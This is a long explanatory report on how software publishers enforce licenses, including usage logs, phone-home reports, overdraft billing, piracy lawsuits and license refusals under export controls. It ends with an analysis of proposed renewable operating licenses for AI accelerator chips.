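| Borrowing records | Which computer has a license, and until when | Where the computer went and who used it | Delete old logs |
| Reports from the program | The users and computers running suspected unlicensed copies | Copies that can't reach the internet | Block the reports at the firewall |

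Denials show the license server enforcing the limit, so they aren't evidence of a breach. They are useful to a salesperson, and a sudden change in their number may interest an auditor. If a company had 40 denials a week for months and then none, without buying more licenses, it might have found a way around the limit, or it might have finished a large project.

Borrowing records can help an auditor check Ansys' limit of 90 days of borrowing per year. FlexNet's borrowing keyword doesn't enforce this limit because it only limits the length of a single loan. Three 30-day loans would use up the 90 days, so the auditor would have to add up the loans from logs covering the whole year.

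The customer's computers store all these records except the program's own reports. An auditor can look for gaps in the logs or compare them with project files and employees' accounts, but 15 days is enough time for a customer to switch off a second server and delete its log. An accelerator's usage log would have the same weakness if its owner could edit it.

### Programs that report to the publisher

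Some programs contact the publisher when they detect signs of an unlicensed copy. Ansys' *Clickwrap Agreement for Licensed Offerings* (2024) warns in capital letters near the top that the software may report identifying information and its location if someone has tampered with the program or its license keys, or replaced them with unauthorized versions. Ansys' 2025 terms say it can collect computer names, network-card addresses, IP addresses, internet domains and information about users, among other data.

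The details in a usage report can connect a cracked copy to an employer. An IP address may identify only an internet provider, but an email address at the company's domain is stronger evidence. The customer can't delete a report once the publisher has received it.

The reporting code is less useful against a customer that copies a virtual license server along with its genuine license file. The customer hasn't altered the program or the license, so a check for tampering may find nothing wrong. An audit would reveal the duplication if it found both servers.

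A computer on an isolated network can't send reports to the publisher. Chip designers and defense contractors may have good security reasons for such a network, so a lack of reports isn't suspicious. To check the software there, the publisher would have to visit or rely on logs that the customer chose to export, and it might never learn that an isolated network with cracked software existed.

### Charging for extra use

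A publisher can also let customers exceed their limit and charge them later. In FlexNet, it does this with the keyword `OVERDRAFT`:

```
FEATURE crash_solver simco 12.0 31-dec-2027 10 OVERDRAFT=2 SIGN="..."
```

The company has bought ten licenses, but the server will lend up to twelve at once. The administrator can allow fewer extra licenses by setting `MAX_OVERDRAFT` in the options file, for example to avoid an unexpected bill. FlexNet doesn't bill for the extra licenses, so the publisher needs a usage report and a contract that sets their price.

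Siemens, which sells design and simulation software, requires customers to pay for "any excess use" at the current price within 30 days of the invoice. Siemens also keeps its other legal remedies, so the clause doesn't give customers permission to exceed their limits.

For an engineer with a deadline, a later charge is much better than an error message. The publisher also earns money from use it would otherwise have refused. But billing makes counting errors more expensive. If a dropped connection makes the server count one engineer twice, the company could be billed for an extra user who doesn't exist.

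Billing would not help the issuer of an operating license for AI accelerators stop a smuggler from training a model, because the invoice would arrive after training had finished.

### Synopsys v. Ubiquiti

Audits and invoices depend on some cooperation. If a company ignores them, or never signed a contract, the publisher may have to sue.

An August 2017 order in *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc., et al.*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a dispute that began when Ubiquiti, a maker of networking equipment, asked to try Synopsys's software. In 2013 a Ubiquiti employee told Synopsys that the company was interested in 21 licenses. Synopsys gave Ubiquiti a 90-day evaluation license for one program, limited to two computers in San Jose. In April 2014 Synopsys began giving temporary license keys to a Ubiquiti subsidiary in Taiwan. The keys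 allowed one or two copies to run at a time on named computers and expired after two to four weeks.

Synopsys alleged that both companies had lied about their intentions and were running its software with counterfeit keys. It said employees in Taiwan started using counterfeit keys on 16 April, two days after the first temporary keys arrived. Its evidence came from reporting code inside the software. Synopsys counted at least 39,000 uses of counterfeit keys, 66 of them by the employee who had arranged the trial, and linked them to at least 15 names. According to Synopsys, it discovered the use in March 2016 and demanded in May that Ubiquiti stop, but the use continued.

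The court let most of Synopsys' claims proceed. In a later order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to treat computers in Taiwan as automatically exempt from evidence requests. The case never went to trial, and no court decided whether the figure of 39,000 was right. Judge Orrick (2019), in *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al*, granted a joint request to dismiss all claims, with each side paying its own costs. The court also entered a judgment and a permanent injunction that Synopsys and the two companies had agreed on.

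### MGE UPS Systems v. GE

MGE made backup power supplies and the software for servicing them. The software needed a dongle with an expiry date, a password and a maximum number of uses. Hackers had published general instructions for defeating such dongles, and some employees of a rival service company, PMI, obtained a cracked copy of MGE's software. General Electric (GE) bought PMI in 2001, and MGE sued in 2004.

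GE admitted that a former PMI employee's laptop had contained the cracked software, and that PMI had used it five times. MGE alleged 428 uses, some of them after a court had ordered GE to stop. A jury awarded MGE about $4.6 million.

MGE lost all of that money on appeal, as Garza (2010) explained for the court in *MGE UPS Systems Inc v. GE Consumer and Industrial Inc*. MGE had asked for more than $100 million, but the trial judge rejected its expert's calculations because they rested on too little data. The only remaining evidence was a bar graph of PMI's total revenue. Only about 10% of PMI's business servicing backup power supplies came from MGE machines, so the graph didn't show what PMI had earned by using the software.

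MGE also failed to prove that GE or PMI had broken the federal ban on bypassing copy protection. It had no evidence that their employees had disabled the dongle check, and the court held that the ban doesn't cover using a program after someone else has cracked it. Such use can still infringe copyright. The court upheld a permanent injunction against GE, partly because two laptops were still missing.

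With the dongle check removed, MGE had no reliable count of uses, and even an exact count wouldn't have proved how much money it was owed.

### Cadence v. Yunjing

In 2025, Cadence sued a group of Chinese companies that make robot vacuum cleaners under the name Narwal. The companies weren't Cadence customers. According to the March 2026 order, Cadence alleges that they used cracked software with counterfeit license files and ignored its audit requests, which began by 2024.

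Cadence produced spreadsheets of reports from its "Phone Home" system. They listed more than 200,000 unauthorized uses between January 2022 and July 2025, by at least 80 usernames linked to Narwal email addresses. Those numbers suggest widespread use but don't establish how many licenses the companies would have needed. If no more than 20 of those people ever ran the same program at once, 20 floating licenses for it might have been enough.

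Narwal's companies said that their policies prohibited unlicensed software and that employees couldn't sign contracts for them. They identified a website as the source of the Cadence software on their computers. The installer from that site accepted Cadence's license agreement automatically, without giving users a chance to accept it themselves. The companies also said that the software could be installed and used without an internet connection. Cadence would have received no reports from the engineers' computers if they had been kept offline.

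The judge rejected the companies' request to dismiss the case. She held that choosing the automatic installer could count as accepting the agreement, including its audit terms. Narwal had also advertised for engineers who knew Cadence's software, which suggested that it knew its staff needed the programs. A Pennsylvania court had ruled differently in a 2021 case about allegedly pirated Ansys software, finding no contract because the user hadn't paid for a license.

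The companies also argued that US law didn't apply to what they did in China. The judge disagreed, treating the license manager and the license file as a single protection system, part of which Cadence maintained in California. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* considers this the right result but calls its implications "sweeping", because US publishers could use the same argument against users anywhere in the world.

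The ruling lets Cadence continue its case but doesn't establish that its allegations are true. One defendant has filed two antitrust lawsuits in China against Cadence's subsidiaries there. Even if Cadence wins, it may have to collect money from companies that say they have no employees or equipment in the United States.

### Customers' objections

Ubiquiti and its subsidiary called Synopsys' reporting code "spyware". The subsidiary said that Synopsys had hidden the code, which collected usernames, email addresses and network details and examined parts of its systems unrelated to the software. Synopsys replied that anyone downloading the software had to click through a notice explaining that the programs contacted Synopsys to detect piracy.

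In an order on these counterclaims in *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al*, Orrick (2018) accepted that hidden code could go beyond what a customer had agreed to. He dismissed the contested counterclaims because the subsidiary hadn't shown enough financial loss, but let it revise the ones about computer access.

Publishers have tried to answer such complaints in their contracts. Siemens promises that its reporting mechanism doesn't send customers' technical or business data. Ansys requires customers to tell users about the data collection and, where the law requires consent, to get it before letting them use the program. These terms help honest customers understand what the software sends, but they are less help to an employee who unknowingly starts a cracked copy that a colleague installed.

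Publishers are also accused of using the threat of a lawsuit to sell licenses. The company that supplied Synopsys' reporting code had a sister company that contacted suspected users and asked for payment. Ubiquiti's subsidiary called the fees "exorbitant" and accused Synopsys of waiting two and a half years to claim more money. Synopsys said it had discovered the use only two months before the demand. The judge found the fraud theory implausible because it depended on Synopsys having expected its customers to keep using the software after their trial licenses expired.

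Revenera's advice on finding sales leads shows that the commercial motive is real. Customers therefore have good reason to insist on seeing the evidence before paying, though the motive doesn't make a particular claim false. They can also object to the scope of an audit. FTI Consulting describes a case in which the judge was concerned that an audit clause's purpose was too broad.

Customers also dispute what the reports prove. A report can show that a program ran with a counterfeit key, but not whether the company knew the key was counterfeit. In 2019 Synopsys had data showing more than 15,000 uses of counterfeit keys by people associated with AzurEngine, which had no current license. According to Judge Burns, AzurEngine said it believed a Chinese business partner had given it valid access.

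Publishers therefore often want to examine the computers too. In its *Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* against the University of Rhode Island, Synopsys already had usernames and network-card addresses, but it asked the court for permission to copy and analyze the university's devices. Examining devices could reveal who installed the software or show that the reports listed the wrong machine. It could also expose research and personal files unrelated to the license.

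## Licenses refused under export controls and sanctions

Publishers have also cut off customers who paid their bills and kept to their contracts, because a government required it. News reports often describe such a customer as "banned" from the software, which can mean several different things. Suppose the company with ten crash solver licenses came under US restrictions on 1 July 2026:

- **A halt to new sales** would stop the company from buying an eleventh license, but its engineers could go on using the ten.
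- **Loss of support and updates** would leave it with the current version. If the license server's motherboard failed, it couldn't get a file for the new hostid.
- **Refusal to renew** would stop the solver when its licenses expire on 31 December 2027. The four mesher licenses are permanent, so they would keep working.
- **Deactivation** would stop installed software before its license expired. With an ordinary FlexNet license file, the publisher can't do this remotely.
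- **Continued use** of the existing licenses could therefore last 18 months for the solver, and as long as the server did for the mesher.

### When a license key counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, keeps an Entity List of organizations it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. American companies need the bureau's permission to send these organizations controlled products, including most commercial software.

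In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) clarified how export controls apply to software keys. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys* explains that a key falls under the same controls as the program it unlocks. A renewal key may need permission even if the first key didn't, for example because the customer has since been added to the Entity List.

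The table compares three cases. The last row is mostly an inference from how license files work.

| | Harbin universities, 2020 | Synopsys in China, 2025 | Russia, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New sales | Needed US permission, normally refused | Reportedly stopped | At least six publishers suspended or ended business |
| Support and updates | MathWorks refused support | Synopsys later worked to restore "access" | Altair continued support for customers not under sanctions |
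| Renewal | Needed US permission | Probably blocked for 34 days | Depended on the publisher and the customer |
| Deactivation | Students reported it, but MathWorks' role is unconfirmed | Not mentioned in Synopsys' announcements | Autodesk's own employees didn't know what to expect |
| Continued use | Likely with a local license file | Likely until a license expired | Likely until a license expired |

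### MATLAB at two universities in Harbin

On 5 June 2020 a US rule added Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University, in northeast China, to the Entity List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), both had acquired or tried to acquire American products for Chinese military programs, and the institute had sought US technology for missiles. The bureau required an export license to send either university any product covered by US export rules, and said it would presume refusal when reviewing applications. It exempted shipments already on their way. The rule restricts exports and transfers but not the use of software that a university already has.

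The ban affected students within about a week. Lew and Xue reported in *US military ban locks two Chinese universities out of popular software* that the institute had learned of the ban over a weekend and didn't yet know how many students or subjects it would affect. *Chinese FM responds to MATLAB's ban on two Chinese universities* (2020), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, quotes an email in which MathWorks told users it was "prohibited from providing technical or customer support" to students at either university. The email is good evidence that students lost support, but not that installed copies stopped working.

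The evidence for deactivation is weaker. It comes from *Going to heaven?*, a repost of Chinese press reports on Vocal, a site for user-submitted articles. According to the article, students reported on 11 June that they had received notices cancelling their MATLAB activation and couldn't reset their passwords. The article describes the software as both deactivated and about to expire, so it's hard to tell whether the students' copies had already stopped working.

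An installed copy of MATLAB can be disabled from a website. According to MathWorks' *Why do I get a "Deactivation Required" message when I start MATLAB?* (2011), one cause of that message is that the user or the license administrator has deactivated the copy in the License Center. The copy presumably has to contact MathWorks before the deactivation takes effect. MathWorks seems to have made no public statement about Harbin, so it is unclear whether the company deactivated anything there itself.

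Published accounts don't seem to establish whether offline copies kept running. A campus license server would normally have kept issuing licenses until its license file expired, as such servers could during the 2025 ransomware outage, but the universities might still have told people to stop using the software. One student told reporters that researchers could no longer publish papers based on MATLAB, which would affect even those whose copies still worked.

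Students disagreed about how much losing MATLAB mattered. One said classes wouldn't suffer much, while a graduate of the institute said final-year projects and postgraduate research needed it for simulations. Both could be right, since an introductory course can switch programs more easily than a research group with years of MATLAB code.

How soon a university's users could lose access to MATLAB now depends partly on how they activate it. In August 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *MATLAB License Renewal Notice* (2026) announced the renewal of its campus-wide license. People with release R2023b or later could refresh an expired copy by signing out of their MathWorks account and back in. Those with older releases had to reactivate over the internet, and computer labs needed a new license file. If MathWorks had to refuse such a renewal, everyone would lose access when the license expired.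 People who sign in could lose it sooner if MathWorks blocked their accounts.

### Chip design software in China for 34 days

The next case briefly affected customers throughout China. On 28 May 2025, an investor asked Synopsys about reports that the US government had told publishers of chip design software to stop selling there. Synopsys replied that it hadn't received a letter from the government. The next day, Synopsys (2025) announced that one had arrived and withdrew the financial forecasts it had just discussed with investors.

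Synopsys had stopped taking new orders in China by Friday, according to a Reuters report cited in Schnitger Corporation's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025). EDA (electronic design automation) is chip design software. insideHPC's *White House Imposing Export Restrictions on EDA Software to China* (2025) named Cadence and Siemens as affected too, and Cadence issued a press release that Thursday.

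The restrictions ended on 2 July, when BIS withdrew the letter. Synopsys (2025) said it was "working to restore access to the recently restricted products in China", so it had probably done more than refuse new orders. It did not specify in the statement whether "access" meant downloads, support, new license keys or the use of installed programs.

A customer with a license file on its own server could probably have kept designing chips throughout the 34-day refusal, unless the license expired. On the same assumptions as for the MathWorks outage, licenses would have expired for about 9% of customers with one-year licenses and everyone with a 30-day license. A customer whose license had a year left might have noticed only that it couldn't buy more licenses.

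The episode was a warning even to that customer that a company could start designing a chip with valid licenses and be unable to renew them before it finished, since a design can take longer than a year.

### Western publishers leave Russia

Within about two weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, several publishers announced that they were suspending business in Russia. They used similar words for measures that could affect an existing customer very differently.

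Autodesk's *Responding to the crisis in Ukraine* (2022) announced that the company was suspending its business in Russia immediately, but didn't make clear whether the software would keep working for people who had already bought licenses. WN Hub's *Autodesk has suspended its activities in Russia* reported that even Autodesk's employees didn't know.

PTC said it would end all business operations and sales in Russia, according to Schnitger Corporation's *The PLMish world steps up to support Ukraine* (2022), which also cited a Financial Times report that Siemens had suspended its business there. Dassault Systèmes (2022) announced on 9 March that it had been suspending its Russian operations since the previous week and that "many aspects" of the business had ceased. Ansys (2022) said it had suspended sales and business development consulting in Russia and Belarus.

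Altair (2022), which publishes simulation software, made the clearest distinction between new and existing customers. It stopped all new business in Russia and Belarus and paused all business with Russian customers affected by sanctions, but promised to keep supporting unaffected existing customers. Two Russian companies with the same Altair program could therefore have been treated differently if a government had sanctioned only one of them.

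A halt to sales would have changed little at first for a Russian company with a permanent license on its own server, but the risk would have grown as the server aged and needed replacing. A company with an annual license had at most a year before it expired. Even a publisher that wanted to renew it might later have needed permission under the US rule on software keys. Barnes & Thornburg notes that this rule matters particularly for Russia and Belarus, where export controls cover many ordinary types of software.

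In each of these cases, a refusal to renew took effect only as existing licenses expired, so a customer with a one-year license could keep using the software for up to a year after the refusal.

### What users do when a publisher refuses them

Court records and purchasing documents give the best evidence that users turn to third parties. Lew (2020) reported in *Another Chinese school dodges US software export controls* that Beihang University, an aeronautics school in Beijing, had obtained MATLAB and Adobe's Creative Cloud through other companies in China. The US had restricted the university for almost 20 years by then. The report relied on the university's tender documents. Trade lawyers described buying through third parties as a common way to evade US sanctions.

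Soong, an American seller, admitted to a similar arrangement. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, he knew in April 2017 that Beihang University was on the Entity List and that selling it CIFER, an engineering program, required permission. The next month a representative of the university suggested buying the program in the name of a small third-party company, and Soong went ahead without permission. A valid license file wouldn't have revealed the deception, because it doesn't show who is using the program.

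Published research can show that a restricted institution is still using a program, but usually not how the institution obtained it. The South China Morning Post used academic papers and media reports to identify Chinese military research institutes working with American software, including Ansys simulation software. The published results would look the same whether an institute had a license that predated the restrictions, an old version, a copy bought through another company or a cracked copy.

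There is less evidence that people turn to cracked software after being refused a license. The Syrian who turned to CRACK99 after an American publisher refused the sale is a single case. Students in Harbin told reporters about free, open-source alternatives to MATLAB, but any who had switched to a cracked copy would have had little reason to mention it.

The Harbin ban also led two professors at Peking University to start work on Beitai Tianyuan, a Chinese program meant to replace MATLAB. They had a prototype within six months. By 2024 more than 300 universities and 100 research institutes and companies had adopted it, according to Peking University's *From "Firecracker" to Breakthrough* (2025). China's industry ministry later named it as software capable of replacing MATLAB.

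These figures come from the university that developed the program, and institutions can adopt it while still using MATLAB. Some online commenters called it a "firecracker" next to an atomic bomb. Still, hundreds of other universities adopted it after the US cut off two. Customers who can still renew may look for a substitute when they see a publisher refuse someone else.

### Cadence and the customer with two names

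A publisher can refuse a restricted customer only if it knows who the customer is. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Cadence had supplied China's National University of Defense Technology, which answers to the country's military leadership. The US added the university to the Entity List in February 2015 for using American parts in supercomputers that it believed supported nuclear weapons simulations.

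Cadence's Chinese subsidiary continued to supply the university until September 2020 under the name Central South CAD Center. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 56 sales and loans after the ban, worth about $45.3 million. Cadence had plenty of clues to the customer's identity:

- Its database gave the center's address as 54 Beiya Road, which doesn't exist. NUDT's campus includes 54 Deya Road.
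- Staff invited the center's employees to training abroad with letters addressed to NUDT's School of Computer.
- Credit checks found almost no trace of the center in English or Chinese.
- Technicians serviced equipment on the university's campus. One called it a "military based campus", and another noted that the facility had no internet access.

Some of the people who understood these clues were sales staff, who earned commissions and so had a reason to keep quiet. The head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2019 Cadence asked the center, the customer it was supposed to be checking, for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved. Cadence's American lawyers discovered the connection only in 2020, after a change in the export rules led them to investigate customers more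 closely.

Most of the $45.3 million was for hardware, so Cadence's technicians had to visit the site. Software alone accounted for about $2.6 million. A publisher that sells only software may never send anyone to a customer's site, and it would learn much less from a hostid and a purchase order than Cadence's staff knew. The issuer of operating licenses for AI accelerators could make the same mistake and renew a chip's license on time for a front company.

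After Cadence stopped supplying the center, it transferred the center's software and chip design contracts to Phytium, a chip company that shared some staff with the center. One Cadence employee called the two organizations "the same customer". Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium in March 2021, days before the US added it to the Entity List.

Between 2016 and 2021, gaps in Cadence's customer checks let three companies, the chipmakers Mikron and SMIC and the telecommunications company Huawei, download its software after they had been added to the restricted list. But Cadence had stopped sending them license keys, so they couldn't unlock most of what they downloaded without cracking it.

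After the two agencies credited each other's fines, Cadence owed more than $140 million. BIS also ordered two internal audits of Cadence's export compliance. The first covers the year to the end of August 2026, with a report due by March 2027, and the second covers the following year.

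## Renewable licenses for disconnected AI accelerators

A publisher can refuse to renew a restricted customer's software license, but an AI accelerator needs no renewal, so anyone who smuggles the chip past export controls can run it until it wears out. If the chip needed an operating license, it would stop working once the issuer refused to renew the license, even at a site with no network connection. James Petrie, a researcher in AI governance, has proposed two designs for this, neither of which is a product. One needs only new firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip, and the other needs new circuits.

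### A license measured in clock cycles

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a license as a small signed file that allows one chip a certain amount of use. This invented example has the fields Petrie lists:

```
chip_id=A41F-7C09 license_id=18 cycles=1000000000000000 signature="..."
```

It resembles a FlexNet FEATURE line, with a number of clock cycles in place of the expiry date. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. A regulator signs the license with its private key, and the firmware contains the matching public key. The chip would use the license like this:

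1. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, so that the owner can't replace the firmware with an altered version.
2. It looks in its memory for a license with a valid signature, its own chip ID and a higher license number than any it has used before.
3. If there isn't one, it reports an error and does no computing.
4. If there is one, it permanently records the license number and adds the cycles to a meter.
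5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At an assumed clock speed of 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, it would last about a week:

**10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) = 588,235 seconds, or 6.8 days**

The record of used licenses stops an owner from loading the same file again. Petrie suggests keeping it in fuses, tiny parts of the chip that can change only once. An owner could undo a record on disk by restoring an old copy, but can't reset a blown fuse. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If each license used one, 100 fuses would allow 681 days of continuous running at 6.8 days per license. For 100 fuses to last five years, each license would have to cover about 18 days.

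Restarts use up the fuses faster, because the chip loses the rest of its current license whenever the power goes off. For chips without enough secure memory, Petrie suggests putting a nonce in each request instead.

To license chips at an air-gapped site, one with no connection to outside networks, the owner would collect the chip IDs and send them to the regulator by email or through a web portal. Someone could then carry the signed licenses in on a USB stick. The regulator needs only the IDs to prepare a license, so it can sign several in advance. Petrie thinks the chip's manufacturer could distribute the licenses but shouldn't decide who gets them, because it might approve a customer to avoid bad publicity.

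In 2024 Petrie estimated that a prototype would take about three months and a more robust version about six months. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used accelerator, already appeared to have the necessary security features, although public documents didn't show how much secure memory was free. For chips already sold, Petrie suggested making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Neither incentive would persuade someone who had smuggled a chip and didn't expect a warranty, so the design would mainly affect chips that left the factory with the firmware installed.

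### Thousands of checks on one chip

The firmware design depends on a single license check, so an attacker who defeats it controls the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 paper *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes replacing that check with thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block allows a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, only while the block has a current license. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

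Each block generates its own nonce, a 128-bit random number. The owner collects the nonces and sends them to the issuer, which signs a license for each one. The block checks the signature and adds the licensed amount to its allowance. The allowance falls by one with each operation and starts at zero every time the chip powers up, so the owner has no stored allowance to restore from a backup.

A block would accept an old license only if it happened to generate the same nonce again. To estimate the chance of that, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licenses per block per day for five years. The paper gives the total as 36 × 10¹² past licenses, but its own figures give about a tenth of that:

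**10³ × 10⁶ × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹²**

There are 2¹²⁸ possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches any of these is about 1 in 10²⁶, not the paper's figure of 1 in 10²⁵. Either chance is negligible, provided the nonces are random. In case they aren't, Petrie suggests that some blocks instead use a permanent counter, which never repeats a value.

The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add about 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors in an H100. The data is more of a nuisance at a disconnected site, where someone has to carry it out at every renewal. A thousand 16-byte nonces come to 16 kB per chip, or 160 MB for 10,000 chips, which fits easily on a USB stick. But Petrie acknowledges that owners of air-gapped data centers may worry about secret data leaving with the nonces, and it is hard to inspect random numbers for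 hidden messages.

Restarts are also a bigger problem here than in the firmware design, which can keep spare licenses in storage. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips restarts once every 100 days and new licenses take a day to arrive. About 100 chips would be waiting for a license at any time, which the site could tolerate. But a power cut would stop all 10,000 until the courier returned with new licenses.

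### What has to stay secure

Both designs assume that the owner has the chip and may try to run it without a license. The table gives the main security assumptions and the defenses Petrie proposes.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails | Proposed defenses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the issuer can sign licenses | A thief can license every chip that accepts the stolen key | Several signers, specially protected key storage, different keys for different batches of chips |
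| The chip runs only approved firmware | The owner can remove a firmware license check | Signature checks at startup, and a one-way record that blocks old versions |
| No license works twice | One license could last indefinitely | Fuses, or a new nonce for each license |
| The meter counts correctly | A license lasts too long | Several meters that the chip compares |
| The owner can't alter the circuits | A chip runs without a license | Thousands of separate blocks, tamper-resistant packaging, surprise inspections |
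| The manufacturer builds the chip as designed | A hidden flaw could unlock chips or disable honest owners' chips | Outside audits, and close examination of some finished chips |

Petrie's main concern is an attack that works on thousands of chips. The security blocks are meant to withstand a secret project with a billion dollars and expert staff trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Someone who alters a chip's circuits, unlike someone who cracks a program, has to repeat the work on the next chip. A stolen signing key or a firmware flaw would be more like a software crack, because it could unlock many chips.

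Neither paper reports a test on a working chip. The case for thousands of blocks is plausible, but nobody can measure what an attack would cost until a manufacturer builds the blocks and lets outside researchers try to defeat them.

### Design choices and their software counterparts

Setting back a clock can extend many software licenses, but not one that counts work. However, a license that counts work has no end date, so with the firmware design, an owner could keep an unused license for a year and then run the chip for 6.8 days. That may not matter to an issuer that mainly wants to limit how much training a smuggler can do, because the total amount of work is the same.

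The measure chosen also affects which users notice the limit. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely match the time in use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a January 2024 proposal from RAND, an American research institute, that considered many other measures, including energy, arithmetic operations and data sent between chips. A limit on data sent between chips would mainly affect large jobs that run on many chips, while a limit on clock cycles affects every job.

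The chip ID serves the same purpose as a hostid, but it must be much harder to change than a network-card address. If owners could edit it, one license might work on thousands of chips. The security blocks don't need an ID to reject a copied license, because each license is valid for only one nonce. But a random nonce doesn't show which chip it came from. An approved owner could submit nonces from a smuggled chip instead of one of its own chips, and the issuer would know only how many licenses it had signed. To tie a license to a particular chip, the issuer would need proof of the chip's identity with each request.

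Saving up licenses has an effect similar to borrowing one for a long trip, because the chip can keep running after the issuer stops approving new ones, though a borrowed software license ends on a known date. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licenses, the regulator could require a signed report from the chip showing that the chip has used the earlier ones. At a disconnected site, someone would have to carry that report out.

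Petrie also suggests requiring several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, to sign each license. This resembles a triad's quorum, except that the signers would be separate organizations, possibly in different countries, rather than servers controlled by one customer. The table assumes that each signer is available 99% of the time and has a 1% chance each year of having its key stolen, with all outages and thefts independent.

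| Who has to sign | Time when nobody can renew | Yearly chance that thieves can forge licenses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One signer | 88 hours a year | 1% |
| Any two of three | 2.6 hours a year | 0.03% |
| All three | 260 hours a year | 0.0001% |

Requiring any two of three signatures improves both figures. Requiring all three gives the best protection against theft, but it lets any one signer stop every chip by refusing to sign. The assumption of independence is doubtful here too, because three allied governments might all refuse on the same day for the same political reason.

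The last choice is what the chip does when its license runs out. In Petrie's designs it halts. RAND's proposal also allowed for throttling, either by slowing the chip down or by limiting only some of its functions. Ansys Lumerical similarly becomes read-only when it loses its license server. Throttling is much better than halting for an honest owner whose renewal is late, but it also leaves a smuggler with a useful chip. At 10% of full speed, 10,000 diverted chips would do the work of 1,000 for as long as they lasted. Blocking only the links between chips might be a better compromise, because the owner could still run small jobs but not a large training run.

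### Renewing a seven-day license

Suppose each chip can hold enough licenses for 7 days of continuous running, and its owner renews when 5 days remain. The owner then adds 2 days of licenses every 2 days. If the issuer's systems fail just before a renewal, the site can keep working for 5 days. If the issuer decides to cut off a diverted chip just after a renewal, the revocation delay is 7 days, because the chip can run until its licenses are used up.

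If the limit rises to 30 days, the result depends on when the owner renews:

| | Holds 7 days, renews at 5 | Holds 30 days, renews at 28 | Holds 30 days, renews at 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renewals per year | About 183 | About 183 | About 15 |
| Outage that every site survives | 5 days | 28 days | 5 days |
| Longest revocation delay | 7 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Effect of a ten-day outage | Every site stops for 3 to 5 days | No site stops | About 20% of sites stop, for up to 5 days |

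The ten-day outage is as long as the one that prevented MathWorks' customers from activating licenses in 2025. The last column shows that longer licenses don't help much if owners wait until the last few days to renew. Longer licenses do reduce courier trips from 183 a year to about 15, which a remote site might value more.

Licenses that keep an honest site running through an outage also keep a diverted chip running. The delay before a revocation takes effect is therefore at least as long as the outage that every site is sure to survive, though owners can narrow the gap between the two by renewing more often.

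Whether 30 days is too long depends partly on how much training a smuggler could do in that time. If 10,000 diverted chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and use 40% of that capacity, they would complete about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 7 days and 10²⁵ in 30 days. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The smuggler would reach about 2% of that threshold in a week and 10% in a month. With 100,000 chips, the smuggler would reach it in a month.

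These figures depend on a few conditions:

- Someone has to enforce the limit, because neither of Petrie's designs includes a maximum. The issuer could reject requests that came too soon, or the manufacturer could build a limit into the chip.
- Delivery takes time. If a courier needs a day to bring back new licenses, a site that renews at 5 days can survive only a 4-day outage.
- The chips need uninterrupted power. With security blocks, a restart during an outage would stop the chip at once.
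- The delay starts when the issuer refuses, which could take years if the smuggler uses a false name, as Cadence's restricted customer did.

### Objections and replies

An outage or a refused renewal could stop work that people's lives depend on. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 statement, points out that the company's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. Most of these wouldn't need an operating license if the rule covered only data center accelerators, which made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. But a hospital may also depend on a service that runs in a data center. The issuer could give such a site 30 days of licenses instead of 7, although revocation would then take longer there. Petrie also suggests delivering licenses by satellite link or courier in an emergency.

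Losing the signing key could be even worse than having it stolen. If an attack or accident destroyed every copy, no chip that relied on it could ever get another license. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup is one more copy to guard. Replacing a stolen key would be easier with the firmware design, because an update can change the public key stored in the firmware. Security blocks have the public key built into their circuits. That prevents tampering, but a manufacturer can't change the key in chips it has already sold, so Petrie recommends different keys for different batches.

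The issuer might also misuse its power. A government could cut off a foreign rival in a trade dispute, or a regulator could favor some companies over others. If accelerators had needed seven-day operating licenses in 2025, and the US had refused to renew them during its 34-day restrictions on chip design software, every affected accelerator would have halted within about a week. Requiring signatures from several countries would make misuse harder, but only if some signers were willing to oppose the others. A buyer that trusts none of the signers would still have little protection.

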